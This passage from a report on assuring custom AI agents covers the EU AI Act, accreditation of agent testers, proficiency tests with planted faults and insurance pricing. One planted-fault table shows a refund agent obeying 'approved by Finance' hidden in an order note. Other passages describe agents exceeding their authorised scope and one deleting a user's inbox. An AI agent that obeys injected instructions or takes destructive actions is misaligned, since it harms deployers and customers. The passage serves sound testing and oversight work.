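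Finance does support the sector argument in another way, because its institutions share useful material. A British forum of authorities and firms maintains a library of severe but plausible scenarios, and its 2026 edition includes one in which a criminal uses AI agents to create false staff accounts. That scenario tests whether a bank can withstand an attack, but the forum could add scenarios that test whether the bank's own agent behaves well. Supervisors also see many firms' work. *AI in financial services* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives examples of good and poor practice gathered from supervision, contact with industry and programmes such as AI Live Testing.

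### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 combines a list of sectors and uses with one general set of requirements. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices must. A system is also normally high-risk if it has a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in those areas can be exempt, unless they profile people.

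Few custom agents would need an outside assessor under these rules.

| AI system | High-risk? | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's refund agent | Not normally | No assessment required |
| Clinic's booking agent | Not normally, but yes if it triages emergency patients | The provider, for triage |
| Agent that scores job applicants | Yes | The provider |
| Bank's agent that assesses people's creditworthiness | Yes | The provider |
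| Bank's agent that detects financial fraud | No, the Act exempts this use from the credit category | No assessment required |
| System that identifies people remotely by their faces | Yes, where the law permits it | The provider if it fully applies the relevant standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Safety component of a medical device | Yes, if the device needs outside assessment | The body that assesses the device |

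The provider of the hiring agent would check its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, then declare that the agent conforms. Regulators can investigate later, but a buyer can't tell from the declaration whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent.

Harmonised standards are meant to make these assessments more consistent. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Detailed standards are needed because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Providers have to state their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, but one provider of a hiring agent might report agreement with human recruiters while another reports the share of hired candidates who stayed for a year.

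The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. Partly because of this delay, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The list of uses is still valuable because it draws attention to agents that can cause someone to lose a job or be refused a loan. But it sorts agents by how much harm they might do and has no scale for comparing two agents in the same category.

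### Agents that cross sectors and sectors with few testers

If the clinic lets its booking agent take payments, the agent does work that two sectors regulate. Supporters of sector schemes can argue that assessors could combine modules, with a common core for permissions and stop commands, a health module for patient records and a payments module for money. This would work for many requirements, much as protection profiles do for security products.

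However, modules can miss faults that arise between them. The clinic's agent might write "fertility consultation" in the payment reference, which then appears on a bank statement the patient shares with a relative. The health module might check only the agent's speech and calendar entries, and the payments module only the amount and recipient. An assessor would have to follow the patient's data through the whole deployment to find the leak.

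The clinic's parent company might also have to satisfy several schemes at once. If it operated in the US and Europe, it could hold URAC's accreditation, follow the Joint Commission's guidance, buy agents with AIUC-1 certificates and use some AI that the EU classifies as high-risk. Assessors would ask for much of the same evidence in different forms. Schemes can reduce this duplication by accepting one another's work. The EU AI Act already lets makers of regulated products combine its checks with their existing product assessment.

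Small sectors have a different problem. Suppose a test suite costs £400,000 to build, each deployment handles 10,000 requests a year, and a certain serious failure occurs once in 100,000 requests.

| Deployments in the sector | Cost of the suite per deployment | Expected serious failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | £800 | 50 |
| 20 | £20,000 | 2 |

An industry body that sees 50 failures a year could soon learn what usually causes them, but one that sees only two would need years, and the agents would have changed by then. A small sector would do better to borrow tests from other sectors with similar tasks and pay only for those that depend on its own laws. Ferry companies, for example, could use retailers' refund scenarios and add tests of passengers' rights to compensation for cancelled sailings.

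Committees can also be too slow for a technology that changes every few months, as the EU's late standards suggest. Griffin replied, according to Fierce Healthcare, that accreditation can change faster than regulation. If a safety problem appears, URAC can update its accreditation immediately and notify everyone who holds it. That is an advantage, but frequent updates make results harder to compare, as they do with AIUC-1.

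The hardest objection to answer is that many schemes check paperwork instead of behaviour. Defenders can reply that documents, unlike a single test, show whether an organisation is likely to notice and repair a fault after the assessor leaves. That is a good reason to examine documents, but not to skip testing behaviour. If a clinic recorded no disclosures by its agent in 300 attempts, an assessor could repeat 50 of them with new wording on the clinic's own system. Fifty attempts would be too few to measure a low failure rate, but five disclosures among them would show that the clinic's records were not reliable evidence of how its agent behaves.

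## Does accrediting testers make their verdicts trustworthy?

An assessor who rechecks a clinic's test records is useful only if the assessor knows how to test an agent and reports the results honestly. Accreditation schemes are meant to identify such assessors. The authority running a scheme sets standards for testers and lets them design different tests for different agents.

Cybersecurity firms have worked like this for years. As CIO Influence points out, one penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) may cover a mobile phone and another an aircraft carrier, so no fixed list of tests would suit both. The *CHECK Scheme Standard*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, instead sets requirements for the testing company, its method and its reports. Member companies must also carry out penetration tests regularly.

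### Laboratory accreditation and proficiency tests

The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, use suitable equipment, show that its methods work and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory, read its records and watch staff carry out tests. The body then accredits the laboratory only for particular kinds of test. For example, the *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, lists the locations and activities covered for the accounting firm KPMG.

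Good records don't guarantee correct results, so laboratories also take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the right answer. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. They commonly score each laboratory like this:

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser expects among competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory. If the score is below −3 or above 3, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

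Suppose the samples contain 10 micrograms of lead per litre of water, and σ is 1. A laboratory that reports 10.8 scores 0.8 and passes. One that reports 13.5 scores 3.5, and a competent laboratory would be that far off by chance only about once in 2,000 rounds.

### A proficiency test for agent testers

An organiser could do the same for agent testers by giving them identical copies of a refund agent with known faults. Researchers have already used planted faults to grade test scenarios they generated from an ontology, and the same method could grade testers. Each tester would get the agent's operating envelope, the same number of days and the same budget for running the model. The faults should vary in difficulty.

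| Planted fault | How often it appears | How a tester could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays twice if the payment tool times out | Always | Simulate a timeout |
| Obeys "approved by Finance" in an order note | Half the time | Hide instructions in an order |
| Refuses valid claims for faulty goods | Always | Know what customers are owed |
| Reveals another customer's address late in a long conversation | 5% of the time | Repeat long conversations many times |

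The agent should also do some things that are correct but look wrong, such as refusing a refund on a 31-day-old order when the limit is 30 days. Testers would submit each finding with instructions for reproducing it, and the organiser would replay it. Otherwise, the organiser might count a real fault that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

In an invented round with 20 planted faults and no others, three testers might get these results:

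| Tester | Faults reported | Planted faults found | Share of planted faults found | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | 70% | 7% |
| B | 40 | 17 | 85% | 58% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 30% | 0% |

Everything tester C reported was correct, but it missed most of the faults. B found the most, but a client would have to investigate 23 false alarms. Whether B is better than A depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Twenty faults are also too few to be sure that B finds more than A, whose detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%.

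Luck also affects the scores. A tester who repeats the long conversation 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing the address leak, so even a careful tester would miss it about one time in three. The organiser should therefore judge testers over several rounds, and change the faults each time so that testers can't pass on the answers.

Some laboratory schemes use the participants' average as the accepted value. That would be risky for agent tests, because testers with the same attack tools may all miss the same fault. Planted faults avoid this problem if they resemble the faults of real agents. They would also have helped when the Singapore and South Korean institutes got different scores for the same agents and had no known right answer to check them against.

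Even a well-designed proficiency test shows only what a firm can do when it knows the organiser will check its work. The firm could put its best staff on the reference agent and a trainee on the retailer's.

### The first schemes for AI testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) opened on 14 October 2026. When the government announced it in May, Singapore's Economic Development Board reported that businesses struggled to find capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026). Five firms had been accredited by the launch, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering.

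AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, lists five things that the foundation assesses:

- **Technical competence**: whether the firm can perform the specific tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- **Good standing**: its track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances**: whether it can stay in business.
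- **Operations**: whether it has the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope**: whether its declared services match what it can actually do.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers specific testing skills, so a buyer with an agent should ask whether a firm's accreditation extends to agents. The guideline the foundation names is the Starter Kit for applications built on language models, which left agents to later guidance that IMDA published on the day AI TAP opened. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the new kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions.

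Four of the five firms had tested applications in the latest round of the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Most were chatbots or similar tools, but Knovel had also tested an accounting product that uses autonomous agents.

The foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the assessment does not cover later changes, differences between deployments or risks from connections to other companies' systems. These exclusions matter for a custom agent because they could include an edit to the refund agent's instructions or a fault in its connection to an outside payment tool.

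Independence is also missing from the five headings, although impartiality is a basic requirement of ISO/IEC 17025. At the foundation's event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove their independence as well as their competence, but under the published criteria it is better evidence of competence than of independence.

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, opened a scheme for AI security testing in August 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls, tools and standards of evidence. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. The scheme's scope suits custom agents well because it includes memory, data sources, tools and the systems that an AI's output affects.

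The first four firms to qualify were Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from Britain, and Swarmnetics from Singapore, according to *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026). None is among AI TAP's first five. CREST separately accredits firms that use AI in their own penetration tests, and buyers could easily confuse the two accreditations. Security testers look mainly for ways to attack a system, so a retailer may need a different kind of tester to check whether its agent refuses refunds that customers are owed.

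Some accredited bodies certify AI management systems and don't test agents at all. BSI (2025) reports that in November 2025 it became the first body UKAS accredited to certify these systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Checking a developer's tests or designing new ones

The skills a tester needs depend on the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, distinguishes confirming a developer's tests from applying the assessor's own methods, which it calls a robustness assessment. The Forum writes about models, but the distinction is just as useful for custom agents.

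An assessor could confirm the retailer's tests of the refund agent by rerunning its 300 requests for more than £50, checking whether those requests are a good test of the payment limit, or judging whether the results support the retailer's claim that the agent is ready for use. Rerunning the tests may reveal a coding error or a result that depends on one setting, but it will not reveal a fault that the retailer never thought to test for, such as a second payment after a timeout.

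An assessor who designs new tests has a better chance of finding that fault. But the Forum warns that outside assessors' methods vary in quality, that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill, and that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare. Assessors should get similar results when they rerun the same tests, but their results may not be comparable if each designs its own.

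A proficiency test with planted faults would measure how well assessors design their own tests. An organiser could measure how well they check other people's tests by giving them a test report with planted errors. The report might count 50 variants of one request as independent trials, or claim that the agent never overpaid when the simulated payment tool had been broken throughout. Assessors who are good at finding faults in agents could still be poor at finding errors in reports, so a scheme should accredit the two skills separately.

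### The experiment with pollution auditors

Competent testers may still be lenient to win repeat business, as Zeltser warned about AIUC-1's auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies the effects of changing this incentive.

They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. Audit teams already needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also remove auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

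The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

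The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors under those rules reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but in the repeat readings, 59% were above it. Auditors had also reported suspiciously many plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Old rules | New rules |
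|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this share by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly.

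Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. They held the same certification in both cases, so certification alone was not enough to make them report truthfully.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but they did not randomise its introduction. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

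### Who selects and pays AI testers?

A retailer that commissions a test just to find and fix faults has little reason to want a lenient tester. The conflict of interest arises when a vendor or deployer uses the report to persuade a buyer, insurer or regulator, as plants in Gujarat did every year.

Under AI TAP and CREST's scheme, the client chooses and pays an accredited firm. The AI Verify Foundation may introduce firms to clients, but it does not assign them. Its published criteria do not include repeat tests of a firm's work or extra pay for accuracy, and Compare the Cloud's account of CREST's scheme does not mention either. AI TAP's annual renewal is closer to the recertification that Gujarat's auditors faced before the experiment. AIUC itself runs the attacks for AIUC-1, but the vendor still chooses the auditor.

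Repeat tests would probably be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. If a scheme rechecked a random 20% of each firm's assignments, and a firm falsified ten reports, there would be an 11% chance that none of the ten would be rechecked (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If each recheck cost half as much as the original test, rechecking would add 10% to the cost of testing.

The second tester would need a saved copy of the agent's configuration and test data. The typical repeat reading in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and a retailer might change its agent's instructions in that time. The tester would also have to allow for chance. If the first tester saw two leaks in 300 attempts and the second saw four, both could easily be reporting honestly.

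A scheme's managers could also look for results that cluster just above a pass mark, as the pollution readings clustered just below the limit. If the pass mark were 95% and nearly all of one firm's clients scored between 95% and 96%, the firm might be adjusting its results, or the clients might have repaired their agents until they passed. Plants in Gujarat could similarly have been aiming just below the limit, but repeat readings ruled this out.

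Random assignment would be harder while there are so few accredited testers. A clinic's agent needs a tester who understands patient records, and perhaps only one of AI TAP's five firms would qualify. With more firms, a regulator or industry body could pick a tester at random from those accredited for the right kind of test and pay it from a fund that all deployers contribute to. Until then, the buyer could choose and pay the tester, although this becomes wasteful if 50 retailers each pay to test the same product.

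### Competent testers with different tests

Even two skilled and honest firms can produce failure rates that aren't comparable, for example if one simulates ordinary customers and the other attacks the agent. Laboratories that measure lead avoid this problem because they all report the same quantity, such as micrograms per litre, so a reader who trusts the laboratories can compare their results. Agent testers have no equivalent unit. Accreditation can reduce differences caused by careless testing, but it can't remove differences in the tasks, the harness or the definition of a failure.

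Scores from proficiency tests could help a little. Suppose tester A, who found 70% of the planted faults, reports seven faults in one refund agent, while tester C, who found 30%, reports six in another. Dividing each count by the tester's detection rate gives a rough estimate of the total number of faults:

First agent: 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

Second agent: 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20

The second agent probably has more faults, although its report lists fewer. But the detection rates are uncertain because they come from only 20 planted faults. That uncertainty alone means the first agent could have about 8 to 15 faults and the second about 11 to 50. The calculation also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and it gives a rude reply the same weight as a double payment.

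Singapore is dealing with comparability separately, through the ISO/IEC 42119-8 standard that IMDA and EnterpriseSG are promoting. An accreditation scheme could combine the two approaches by requiring every accredited firm to run the same 200 scenarios on any refund agent, in the same harness, before starting its own tests. Buyers could then compare agents on the shared scenarios and learn from each firm's own tests about faults those scenarios missed.

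## Can insurers price the safety of a deployment?

Insurers express every risk in money, which gives them a common unit that agent testers lack. An insurer can cover a retailer's refund agent and a clinic's booking agent, and charge an annual premium for each, even if the agents' tests have nothing in common. If the clinic pays twice as much as the retailer for the same cover, the insurer, which has money at stake, seems to have judged the clinic's agent twice as risky.

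Insurers start from expected loss when they set a premium. They lose money if they underestimate it, so they have an incentive to be accurate, which a vendor's own testers may lack. How much a buyer or regulator can learn from the premium depends on how the insurer calculated it.

### From questionnaire to premium

Underwriters decide whether to insure something, on what terms and at what price, and they usually begin by asking questions. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern their use. Klaimee, a start-up, scans public data about the agent, asks 30 questions about its governance and then sends it more than 100 test prompts, in under 24 hours. An agent that handled 100 independent prompts without a failure could still fail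 about 3% of the time.

The underwriter uses the answers to work out the exposure, which is what the agent could affect and how much it could lose. The Insurance Journal opinion article *If AI Compute Is an Investable Asset, AI Agency Must Become Insurable* (2026) compares a marketing department's writing assistant with a procurement agent that can approve purchases of up to $500,000. Both may run on the same model, but only the procurement agent can spend the company's money. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers should base prices mainly on exposure, especially the agent's permissions, rather than on the client's revenue alone.

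For a custom agent, the underwriter can often calculate the size of a loss from the configuration. Suppose fraudsters discover how to make the refund agent pay false claims. It can pay up to £50 at a time and 100 refunds an hour, and staff would notice after 12 hours:

£50 × 100 × 12 = £60,000

If staff checked every six hours, the loss would halve. The underwriter can confirm the refund limit and hourly cap in the payment tool's code.

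Frequency is harder to estimate. Zhu recommends that insurers build a library of loss scenarios and borrow evidence about severity from related claims, such as those for cyber attacks and faulty professional services. But neither method shows how often fraudsters will attack this particular agent. In the invented example below, the underwriter has to judge the annual chances.

| | Retailer's refund agent | Clinic's booking agent |
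|---|---|---|
| Insured event | Fraudsters obtain false refunds | Agent discloses many patients' records |
| Chance in a year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss per event | £60,000 | £200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £1,200 | £1,000 |
| Insurer's part, after a £10,000 deductible | £1,000 | £950 |
| Premium, if claims use 60% of premiums | £1,667 | £1,583 |

The deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays. The rest of the premium covers the insurer's expenses, profit and a margin for bad years. The two agents carry nearly equal risk on these figures, and comparing their test scores could not have shown this.

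The comparison works only if the policies have the same terms. A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the clinic chose a limit of £100,000, its premium would fall to about £833, half the retailer's, although its agent would be no safer. An exclusion, which removes a type of loss from the cover, can also lower the premium without making the agent safer.

Test results can help an underwriter estimate the frequency of losses, but converting one into the other is not simple. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against one refund agent and 3% of the time against another. A fraudster who makes 50 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against the first and 78% against the second, so a threefold difference in the test results becomes a twofold difference in the chance of a successful fraud. With 500 attempts, the fraudster would almost certainly succeed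 against both. The underwriter therefore also needs to know how many attempts the retailer allows before blocking somebody.

### The weight of a clean record

A retailer might expect a discount after two years without a claim. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, use a credibility formula to decide how much a client's own record should count:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

estimated claim rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group's rate

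Here n is the length of the record in policy-years (one policy-year is one deployment insured for one year). The constant k is large when luck explains most of the variation between records, and small when real differences between deployments explain it. For rare claims, k is roughly the group's average claim rate divided by the variance of the true rates. If the average is 2% a year and the true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, then:

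k = 0.02 ÷ 0.01² = 200

Two years of data therefore get a weight of 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. A clean record over those two years lowers the retailer's estimated claim rate from 2% to 1.98%, while a single claim raises it to about 2.5%. The retailer would need 200 years of data for its own record to count as much as the group's.

The formula gives so little weight to a clean record because most bad agents have one too. An agent with a 4% chance of a claim each year, twice the average, has a 92% chance of going two years without a claim.

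A vendor can build a record much faster. If 500 retailers use its refund agent, two years produce 1,000 policy-years, and with the same k the vendor's record gets a weight of 83%. But the formula assumes the claims are independent, and 500 agents from one vendor may share the same faults. The retailers also configure their agents differently, so a good average could hide an agent with a £5,000 refund limit.

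Old claims data also becomes less useful as agents change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC published in July with co-authors including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, predicts that an insurer's advantage from holding claims data will shrink quickly. A retailer that has replaced its agent's model, rewritten the instructions and added a payment tool has little reason to expect the same claim rate.

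### Do certified agents cause fewer claims?

AIUC offers better terms for safer systems and ties the cost and availability of cover directly to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). This makes commercial sense if agents that pass the audit cause fewer or smaller losses. An insurer could check this by comparing claims involving certified and uncertified agents, but it would need many claims.

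Suppose certification halves the annual claim rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer needs this many policy-years in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the chance of detection. An insurer with 500 certified and 500 uncertified agents insured would need more than four and a half years to collect enough data. AIUC would have revised its standard about 18 times by then, so the result would describe a mixture of certificates issued under old versions. For a more serious kind of claim, whose rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, each group would need about 23,500 policy-years.

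Even if certified companies clearly make fewer claims, the certificate might not be the reason. Companies that seek certification may have better staff and more cautious managers, and they might have made fewer claims anyway. To test this, an insurer could pay to certify a randomly chosen half of its applicants, much as the Gujarat researchers randomly assigned plants to new audit rules. It could also count smaller incidents, such as overpayments below the deductible, to get data sooner, but it would then have to show that agents with many small errors also cause more large losses.

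### Policies for AI agents in 2026

In February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers its AI voice agents and could pay out if, for example, an agent gives a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest also lists data leaks and unauthorised advice, and says that clients choose the three to five risks that matter most to them. Neither source names the traditional insurers that carry the risk.

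ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement doesn't give the policy's premium or limit, so outsiders can't tell how much a good result affected the terms. The newsletter article *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* lists limits of up to $50 million for policies sold with AIUC's certificate, but that is the maximum for clients in general, not ElevenLabs's own limit.

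It is also unclear how far the policy protects businesses that build their own agents on ElevenLabs' platform. The company says such agents are up to 75% of the way to certification, which suggests its own certificate doesn't cover them.

In November, Cowbell announced an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, with sales to begin on 1 January 2027. The policy covers an "AI Incident", which can occur when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It can pay for claims by other people and for the business's own losses, including money it can't recover and the cost of an agent stuck in a loop. In one of Cowbell's examples, described by Bacudo, an agent misreads approvals and pays some suppliers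 twice, and the business can't recover all the money because one supplier goes into liquidation.

Parts of this definition depend on what the client has written down. For example, an agent can act without a required approval only if the retailer has required one. An underwriter who wants to avoid disputes would ask for the operating envelope before selling the policy.

Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, which usually lets an insurer set prices and wording without a state regulator's approval. This helps insurers adapt new products quickly but makes policies harder to compare. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its clients' claims.

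Coverage limits for AI insurance range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A premium of a few hundred dollars can't pay for much expert testing, so the cheapest policies probably rely on questionnaires and average rates. More expensive policies can include an assessment of the individual system. Armilla AI, which offers limits of up to $25 million backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, includes independent certification and a risk report with each policy.

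### Exclusions and unpriced risk

Other insurers are trying to avoid these risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American organisation that drafts standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. It lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

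The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes exclusions as more common than explicit AI cover. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, without adding exclusions. QBE, for example, treats AI as amplifying cyber risk and still covers a conventional cyber incident if an AI system contributed to it.

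A refund agent's losses could fall outside both cyber and general liability policies. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and there may be no such event if the agent pays the wrong people using access it was given. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they are poorly suited to lost money even without the new exclusion. Fenwick calls this "gap risk", because each type of policy may cover only part of what an AI system can do, or none of it.

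Older policies that cover agents often do so by accident. Rosanes reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that weren't designed to cover them. AIUC sells specialist cover and gains if insurers believe this, but the retailer's case illustrates the problem. If the retailer adds a refund agent halfway through the year and its cyber premium stays the same, the premium contains no information about the agent.

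In November, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. In the refund example, the loss depends heavily on the agent's speed. If the agent could pay 10,000 refunds an hour instead of 100, the same 12-hour delay would cost £6 million.

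No insurer appears to have published claim rates for AI agents. Claims Journal reports that there is relatively little historical data on losses caused by AI, and Zhu finds no mature, standardised dataset for agents. The nearest substitute is a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited by Rosanes, in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. That figure doesn't give a claim rate, since one professional may have ten clients and another 10,000, and "linked to AI" covers much more than agents.

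An insurer may struggle to learn from a loss. After an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Zhu recommends that policies require clients to keep logs, approval records and version histories, and that insurers record AI-specific causes of loss from the start. If insurers file a prompt injection and a faulty refund together under "cyber", they can't later calculate a separate rate for either.

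### When many agents fail together

A fire in one shop rarely starts a fire in another city, so a large insurer can predict its annual fire claims fairly well. Failures of AI agents are less independent. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), so a faulty model update could affect unrelated retailers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a £50,000 loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing £500,000 in total. If the agents fail independently, it will see more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, on average.

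Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a shared model. In any year there is a 1% chance of an update that makes half the agents fail. The long-run average is still ten claims a year, but the pattern is very different:

| | Typical number of claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year (99% of years) | 5 | £250,000 |
| Year with a faulty update (1% of years) | About 500 | About £25 million |

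The insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no faulty update in its first ten years. It would then record about five claims a year and might conclude that the agents were half as risky as they are. More data from years without a faulty update would make it more confident in a price that is too low.

Such events happen with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers a severe AI event with direct losses of about $100 billion, which Rosanes describes as a scenario, not a forecast.

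Insurers can limit how many of their clients use the same model. They can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Zhu expects quota-share reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims, to be useful while loss data is scarce. But reinsurers can also end up with many policies that depend on the same model.

These measures make the premium less useful as a common scale for safety. An insurer that already covers 900 agents on Model M may charge the retailer more than an insurer that covers none, because another Model M agent adds more to the first insurer's losses in its worst year. Both prices can be correct for the same agent, since each includes the effect on the insurer's other business.

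Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Such exclusions would make ordinary claims easier to price, but they would leave deployers without cover when they most need it.

### Losses that premiums leave out

A liability insurer pays only when somebody makes a successful claim, so its expected cost can be much smaller than the harm. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers who are each owed £30. The customers lose £30,000. If only 20 pursue the retailer, the retailer has to pay back £600. That is below the £10,000 deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. Cowbell's policy may cover consumer redress where the law permits, but customers who give up still won't appear in the claims figures. A regulator who relied on premiums would therefore overlook the fault that the CMA warns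 businesses about.

Patients have a similar problem. If the booking agent reveals a patient's diagnosis to a relative, the patient may never find out how the relative knew. Others may suffer distress for which a court would award very little or nothing.

The price of a policy also excludes any part of a loss above the policy's limit. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, which would cause a loss of £1 million for one and £50 million for the other. With a £1 million limit and no deductible, the insurer expects to pay £10,000 a year for either agent, although the expected harm from the second is £500,000 a year. If the £50 million loss bankrupted the deployer, the people harmed might bear most of the remaining £49 million.

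Competition affects the price too. An insurer that wants to enter a new market may charge less than the expected loss, and AIUC expects to lose money at first. After a few expensive claims, insurers may all raise their prices. The retailer's premium could double in a year when its agent had not changed.

### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because it also began with little claims data and clients whose systems kept changing. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined the documents that US insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers set a base price from a client's revenue or assets and then adjusted it. Some had so little data that they looked at competitors' prices. A company that compared two such premiums would have learned little about the difference in security between the two clients.

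Supporters of cyber insurance hoped that insurers would make their clients safer by charging careless companies more and refusing to cover the worst. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the British think tank RUSI, concluded that the industry had not yet fulfilled those hopes.

Insurers became stricter around the same time because ransomware attacks were costing them a lot of money. Many began to require better backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity). Companies had to comply to get cover, which is good evidence that insurers can change clients' behaviour when claims are expensive. It is weaker evidence that the requirements reduced attacks, because many companies were improving their security anyway and criminals were changing their methods.

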